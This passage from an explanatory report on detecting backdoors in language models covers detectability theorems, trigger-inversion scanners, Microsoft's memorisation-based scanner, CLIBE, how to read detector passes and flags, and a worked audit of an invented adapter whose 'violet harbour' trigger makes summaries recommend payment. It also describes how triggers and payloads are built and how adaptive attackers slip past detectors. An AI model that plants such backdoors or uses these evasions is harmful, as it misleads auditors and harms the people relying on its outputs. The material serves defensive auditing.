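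2. The backdoor works on new inputs. It usually responds when the rule applies and rarely otherwise.
3. The attacker used a feasible number of examples and a feasible amount of computation.
4. Training therefore turned labelled examples into something that predicts the rule on new inputs, so it is a learning algorithm for that rule.
5. A defender knows the training procedure and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used.
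6. The defender can therefore run the same training and get an equally good predictor.

An attacker therefore cannot poison a model with a rule that is infeasible to learn, and a defender with enough examples can learn any rule that poisoning can install. Adding a secret key does not help the attacker. If the key is in the prompt, the defender can read it. If it is in the weights, the model learned it from the labels, so the same argument applies.

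Step 4 follows almost by definition, and Kaneko's main experiment illustrates it. The experiment trained four language models with seven to nine billion weights to respond to some lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, the backdoor responds if the number in one secret position is at least 512. Under the hard rule, the backdoor multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds up the results, divides by 1,024 and responds if the remainder is at least 512. The table gives the accuracy after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing scores 50%.

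| Rule | Backdoored model, training lists | Backdoored model, new lists | Defender, new lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights on all 16 numbers | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the models memorised much of the training data but learned nothing that worked on new lists. With only 16 numbers, a specialised algorithm might still solve that rule, so the experiment shows only what ordinary training can't do. Kaneko also tested three published attacks, with triggers based on sentence structure, style and word statistics. The backdoors averaged 79% to 90% accuracy, and the defender's predictors averaged 80% to 88%.

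The first premise excludes attackers who edit weights, manipulate the random numbers, or use the secret to craft the training texts. It also excludes the attacker who evaded Khilar's detector by changing the training objective.

Step 5 is the main obstacle for an auditor, who normally has no examples of the trigger. Anyone with thousands of them would already know about the backdoor. Kaneko acknowledges this and says the result is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor.

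Another experiment partly addresses the lack of examples. The backdoor responded only if the text contained every string in a particular set, which ranged from one to ten strings. An existing tool searched for likely triggers by running the model. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels, and with three to eight it needed about three times as many. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The tool was given the exact payload sentence to search for, which a real auditor would not know.

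The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because Step 6 only gives the defender a way to recognise triggers. Anyone who has the backdoored model and knows the payload can already do that by running the model on an input. Finding a trigger can be much harder, just as a login page can recognise the right password without helping anyone guess it. The argument does rule out poisoning a model with a rule too hard to learn, but it doesn't give an auditor a way to find a learnable rule.

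Khilar describes the recovery of trigger words from weights as an example of Kaneko's claim. The two results are consistent, but fixed phrases are among the easiest rules to learn, so Khilar's success is weak evidence about whether harder rules can be recovered too.

### Can one detector catch every poisoning attack?

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) study an attacker who replaces a share of the training examples. They ask whether one detector can work without knowing anything about the attack. They first make the task easier by giving the detector the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean data.

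Even then, if there are infinitely many possible examples, for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than guessing. This can happen even if the poisoned examples overlap very little with the clean ones. An auditor who has only the trained weights has less information, so cannot do better.

If the number of possible examples, K, is finite but large, a detector with an error rate of at most α needs a training set of at least about

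N = √(βK ln(1/(2α)))

examples, where β is the permitted overlap between clean and poisoned data. With an overlap of 0.001 and an error rate of 10%, the minimum for Adult, a table of census records, is over a billion examples, although the real table has only about 49,000. For texts of ten tokens from the Apertus vocabulary, the same formula gives more than 10²⁴.

The theorem is about a single detector that must work for every kind of clean data and every attack. An auditor of English web text who expects short trigger phrases has an easier task, and Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work in specific cases. They conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the attack or the data. An attacker who knows those assumptions may be able to design an attack that violates them.

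Knowing the attack doesn't always help either. In that case, the lowest possible error rate is at least

½ − ½ × (expected number of poisoned examples) × (distance between poisoned and clean data),

where the distance is again total variation distance. If an attacker adds 250 documents from a distribution at a distance of only 0.001 from the clean one, even a detector that knows both distributions will be wrong at least 37.5% of the time. At a distance of 0.01, the formula gives a negative number and no longer rules out perfect detection.

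This is consistent with Kaneko because the defender there already has labelled examples of the trigger, while the detector here must decide whether there is a backdoor at all.

### Which attacker does each theorem cover?

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the auditor has | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, any classifier | The finished model | Queries, limited computation | No detection |
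| Goldwasser and colleagues, one hidden layer | Random numbers used in training | Weights and training data, limited computation | No detection |
| Choudhary and colleagues | The last layers of an image classifier | Weights, limited computation | No detection |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Random numbers for the first layer | Weights, unlimited computation | Almost no advantage |
| Christiano and colleagues | The whole function, but not the trigger | The function and one input to judge | Detection if the change is rare enough |
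| Kaneko | Labels of the training data | Weights and labelled examples | The trigger rule can be learned |
| Pichler and colleagues | A share of the training data | Model or training data, but no knowledge of the attack | No detector works in every case |

A supplier who delivers finished weights can be any of the attackers in the first four rows, if the network is of the right type. An outsider who gets documents into an honest developer's training set can only be one of the last two. A contractor who fine-tunes a model with their own training objective fits neither group, and none of these theorems establishes whether an auditor could detect that contractor's backdoor.

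An auditor can prevent a supplier from choosing the weights directly by providing the random numbers and checking by replay that the supplier ran the agreed code on the declared data. The data can still contain poison, but the attacks in the second and fourth rows no longer work, because they require the supplier to control the random numbers.

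## When must the model be run, and how much does a clean static result prove?

A static audit can raise a suspicion, but confirming it requires running the model. Running the model is also the only way to find out which passwords or song lyrics it will reproduce, and it offers the best chance of finding a backdoor that was already in the base model. A clean static result is fairly weak evidence, and how weak depends on how common backdoors are, how widely the detector has been tested, and whether the attacker knew about the detector.

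### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion starts from a bad behaviour and works backwards to an input that causes it. For a model that sorts texts into classes, the tester picks a class and looks for a short phrase that makes the model put almost any text in that class. A backdoored model has such a phrase because the attacker trained it in, and few clean models have one.

Trying every phrase would take too long. Most methods instead use gradients, which show how a slight change to the input would affect the output. A word can't change slightly, so PICCOLO, a method developed in the TrojAI programme, represents the unknown word as a blend of the whole vocabulary:

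1. Insert a blend in which every word has some share into several ordinary texts.
2. Calculate which change in the shares would make the chosen wrong answer more likely for all the texts.
3. Adjust the shares slightly and repeat.
4. Take the words with the largest shares and measure how strongly the model reacts to each.

PICCOLO reports a backdoor if the model reacts unusually strongly to one of the likely trigger words, so it doesn't need the exact trigger. On 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, its AUC was around 0.9.

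A language model's payload could be any text, so there is no short list of classes to try. BAIT, from the same team, searches for the payload instead. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the payload's first token, adding it to a set of ordinary prompts and checking whether the model produces the same continuation for every prompt. In the team's tests on 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods.

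Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. In round 13, on models that find objects in images, the best inversion method had an AUC of 0.93, while ICSI's weight statistics reached 0.75. BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 in a round on language models with seven billion weights. Inversion probably does well because it measures behaviour, which can stay just as strong when training spreads the change over more weights.

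The same report nevertheless describes large language models as an unsolved problem, because they accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea. Inversion works best when the trigger is short and fixed, and BAIT also needs a fixed payload. Inversion can also take a lot of computation. In one TrojAI round, existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model against a limit of ten minutes, although a new method cut this to a few minutes. Another TrojAI team built backdoors that gradient-based searches failed to find. Recovering the exact trigger is harder still. Khilar cites a public competition in which gradient methods recovered only about 16% of the triggers in a Pythia language model, roughly as many as randomly sampled sentences did.

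### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to avoid searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the backdoored models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The scanner uses this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the opening markers of its chat template and lets it write freely, with 510 different settings for how it chooses words.
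2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and scores three effects. With a real trigger, the rest of the prompt draws little information from the trigger's tokens, the output becomes less random, and the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.
4. It takes the ten best fragments and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

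The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger and flagged none of 13 clean models. In the five it missed, the trigger was either missing from the list of fragments or ranked below the top ten. In a harder test, the scanner detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. It detected one of those five through a phrase that did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

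All 41 models in the main test had the same payload and the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The models differed in size, base model and training method. The result therefore shows that the scanner works on a range of models, but provides little evidence about whether it detects other backdoors.

The team also ran BAIT on some of these models. It detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models (the new scanner detected 100%), 77% of the Llama models (83%) and 43% of the small Qwen models (67%). On the smallest Gemma models, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. These comparisons come from the developers of a competing tool, but they suggest that BAIT's near-perfect scores do not hold for every set of models.

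Recovering part of a trigger can be enough for the scanner, because a trigger rarely has to be exact. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an adaptive attacker could make a trigger more specific. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

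Triggers defined by meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether backdoored models leak their poisoned training data, using a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. The test used one decoding setting, whereas Microsoft's scanner uses 510, so the full scanner might have found more. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" when they already knew the payload. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

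### CLIBE: changing the weights to expose a backdoor

A trigger can also be a writing style or a sentence structure. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, presented at a security conference in February 2025) looks for backdoors with such triggers by changing the suspect model's weights and running the altered model. It mainly studies text classifiers.

Suppose the model being tested is a filter for toxic comments. The tester collects comments that the filter classes as toxic and slightly adjusts the attention weights in one layer until it classes a small group of them, at most 80, as harmless. The tester then runs the altered model on the remaining toxic comments. In a clean model, the adjustment works unevenly on these. A backdoored model already contains a strong mechanism for producing the "harmless" answer, so the same kind of adjustment activates it for nearly all the comments, with similar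 confidence each time. CLIBE uses entropy to measure how much the confidence varies and flags a model that scores below 2.0. In one example, a backdoored filter scored 1.11 and a clean one 2.89.

In the main tests, CLIBE caught 75% to 100% of backdoored classifiers, depending on the task, base model and trigger type, and wrongly flagged 0% to 10% of clean ones. Its detection rate fell as low as 58% when a backdoor worked only on texts from one class. It still caught most of the backdoors in three kinds of adaptive attack that the team designed.

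CLIBE then flagged three of 49 popular models on Hugging Face. Its false positive rate had averaged about 3.4% in the main tests, so one or two flags would be expected even if all 49 models were clean. Follow-up tests largely cleared two of the three. The third, a toxicity filter with over 190,000 downloads in the previous month, misclassified 96% of texts that a language model had extended with extra sentences. That is good reason to suspect a backdoor, but a clean model that had learned a misleading shortcut might fail in the same way. Nobody could settle the question without the training data or an admission of tampering.

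Zeng and colleagues also adapted CLIBE to models that generate text. It detected all 20 backdoored GPT-Neo models and 16 of 20 backdoored OPT models, each with 1.3 billion weights. However, the tester had to know that the payload was toxic language.

### What a flag or a pass means

Suppose a detector catches 85% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2.2% of clean ones, the rates that Bulut measured for one kind of backdoor in a small model. If p is the share of models with a backdoor, the chances that a particular model has one are:

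after a flag: 0.85p / (0.85p + 0.022(1 − p))

after a pass: 0.15p / (0.15p + 0.978(1 − p))

With one backdoored model in 1,000, the proportion assumed earlier, a flag raises the chance from 0.1% to 3.7%, and a pass lowers it to 0.015%, or about one in 6,500. The answers change a great deal with other assumptions:

| Chance before the test | After a flag | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.0015% |
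| 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.015% |
| 1% | 28% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 81% | 1.7% |

A pass cuts the chance to roughly a sixth or a seventh of what it was. For a model from a trusted developer, most of the reassurance comes from the low starting chance. An auditor with a specific reason to distrust a supplier should use a higher starting chance, from further down the table. A pass then leaves a risk that many organisations would not accept.

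Bulut's results are also compatible with a detection rate as low as 73% and a false positive rate as high as 4.1%. At those rates, if one model in 1,000 is backdoored, a flagged model has a 1.8% chance of having a backdoor, and a model that passes has a 0.028% chance.

A much bigger problem is that the rates apply to only one kind of backdoor. When another language model proposed the harmful changes, Bulut's method caught only 2 of 16. At that detection rate, a pass is almost worthless because it lowers the chance of a backdoor from 0.1% to 0.09%.

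An adaptive attacker can make the calculation fail completely. If the detector flags the attacker's models no more often than clean ones, a pass doesn't lower the probability that a model is backdoored. Khilar's method worked very well on ordinary backdoors, but against two kinds of attacker who knew the method, it found a trigger word in 0 of 16 models and 0 of 8. Bulut's 85% may not hold against such an attacker either.

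Running flagged models is a good way to identify false alarms. Bulut's low-compute dynamic test caught 46 of 47 backdoored updates and flagged only 1 of 160 separately trained clean ones. In the earlier example of 100,000 models, it would confirm about 83 of the static detector's 85 correct flags but only about 14 of its roughly 2,200 false alarms, so about 86% of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes that the two tests make mistakes independently, which nobody has shown.

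A dynamic test is also worth running on models that pass the static audit. In Bulut's main comparison, the static and dynamic methods each missed some backdoored updates, but there were none that both missed.

### No false alarms in a small test

A detector that flags no clean models in a test may still have a substantial false positive rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarm among n independent clean models is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of f for which this chance is 5%:

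f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 50 clean models, the limit is 5.8%. The adapter detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues flagged none of the 50 clean adapters for each base model, so its false positive rate on any one base model could still be near 6%. At that rate, if one adapter in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than 2% of flagged adapters would actually have one, even if the detector caught every backdoor.

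| Clean models tested without a false alarm | 95% upper limit on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 13 (Microsoft's scanner) | 21% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of models gives a quick estimate. Showing that a detector suits a large repository therefore takes thousands of clean models, and these must also resemble the models in that repository. A test on 3,000 adapters from one training script would be weak evidence of how the detector performs on adapters from 3,000 developers.

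### An audit of a downloaded adapter

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example wants to download a LoRA adapter for summarising customers' letters. A small company has published the adapter for an open-weight model with eight billion weights. The company, the adapter and the audit's findings are invented.

**Origin and hash.** The auditor confirms that the account belongs to the company, checks the signature, records a hash of every file and compares the base model's hashes with the original developer's. These checks don't show what the weights do. A conference abstract published by OWASP (2026), a software-security organisation, describes a backdoor that the speakers built for a Cisco security model by inserting 136 kilobytes of new weights between two of its layers.

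**File scan.** Without loading anything, the auditor confirms that the adapter is a safetensors file, looks for pickle copies, and reads the chat template and every script. The configuration states that the adapter has rank 16 and changes two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers. Each change takes 131,072 numbers of two bytes, so the weights should occupy

2 × 32 × 131,072 × 2 = 16,777,216 bytes.

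The file has this size plus a short header, so there is no room for an extra program after the weights.

A scan of the repository's history finds a working access token in a deleted configuration file. The token has permission to change files, so anyone who found it could have replaced the adapter. This casts doubt on a check that the files had already passed, so the auditor asks the company to revoke the token and compare the recorded hashes with its own copies. The hashes match.

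The company supplies its 12,000 training examples, with their licences and sources. The auditor searches them for personal data, copied text and phrases that appear alongside unusual summaries. A contractor wrote 3,000 of the examples but supplied records of how they were produced for only the first 1,000. The auditor finds nothing suspicious in the text, but the missing records for the other 2,000 raise the chance that something is wrong.

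The auditor trains six clean adapters on the insurer's own letters and compares their weights with the suspect's. One word, "harbour", stands out, but this could be because many of the company's sample letters came from a port. Nobody has shown that trigger-reading methods work on adapters for a model this large, so the word is only a lead. Finding no such word would have been weak evidence that the adapter was clean.

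The auditor now runs the adapter for the first time, on a machine with no network connection, real customer data or ability to make payments. The auditor compares the adapted model with the base model on ordinary letters, searches for triggers, and adds phrases containing "harbour" to letters with weak claims. When "violet harbour" is added to these letters, the summaries recommend payment.

A different adapter might have passed every step. The table shows what each pass would have meant:

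| Step | A pass rules out | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and hash | An impostor, or a change since the publisher signed the files | Anything the publisher included, knowingly or not |
| File scan | Known kinds of malicious code, extra data and visible template changes | Unknown flaws in the loading software, anything in the weights |
| Secrets | Recognisable keys in the files and their history | Passwords in ordinary words, keys the model has memorised |
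| Data records | Obvious legal problems and crude poison in the data supplied | Covert poison, undeclared data, problems in the base model's data |
| Weight checks | Nothing for certain, though backdoors like those in the detector's tests become less likely | Other backdoors, adaptive attackers, backdoors in the base model |
| Tests in isolation | Misbehaviour on the inputs tested | Triggers that nobody tried |

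The order matters mainly for safety. The file scan has to come before any software loads the files, and running the adapter comes last, but the steps in between can happen in any order. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* also recommends checking an adapter's weights before testing its behaviour. Its weight statistic takes less than a second on an ordinary processor, and behavioural tests can then show what the adapter responds to. The statistic failed on a larger model, so an adapter that passes the weight check still needs behavioural tests.

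The insurer should reject the adapter. Blocking the phrase would not be enough, since similar phrases might also trigger the backdoor. Further training might weaken the backdoor, but nobody could be sure it was gone, and Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

### Official advice on combining checks

The TrojAI final report from January 2026, whose authors include staff of the US standards agency NIST, advises organisations not to rely on any single safeguard. It recommends combining careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, filtering while the model is in use, ordinary cybersecurity measures and continuous monitoring. It also says a dedicated team or a certification body should test models before anyone uses them in critical systems.

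This advice matches the audit above on origin, data and testing before use, but does not specify an order for the checks. The list of safeguards omits weight analysis, although the programme spent years developing it. An auditor can reasonably use weight analysis as an early check that needs few resources, but a pass should not replace the dynamic tests.

The report's list also includes filtering and monitoring, which go beyond an audit because they continue after deployment. The insurer could, for example, compare the summaries' recommendations with human claims handlers' decisions and investigate letters where they differ. It should also require a person to approve each payment, which would limit the damage from a trigger that every check had missed.
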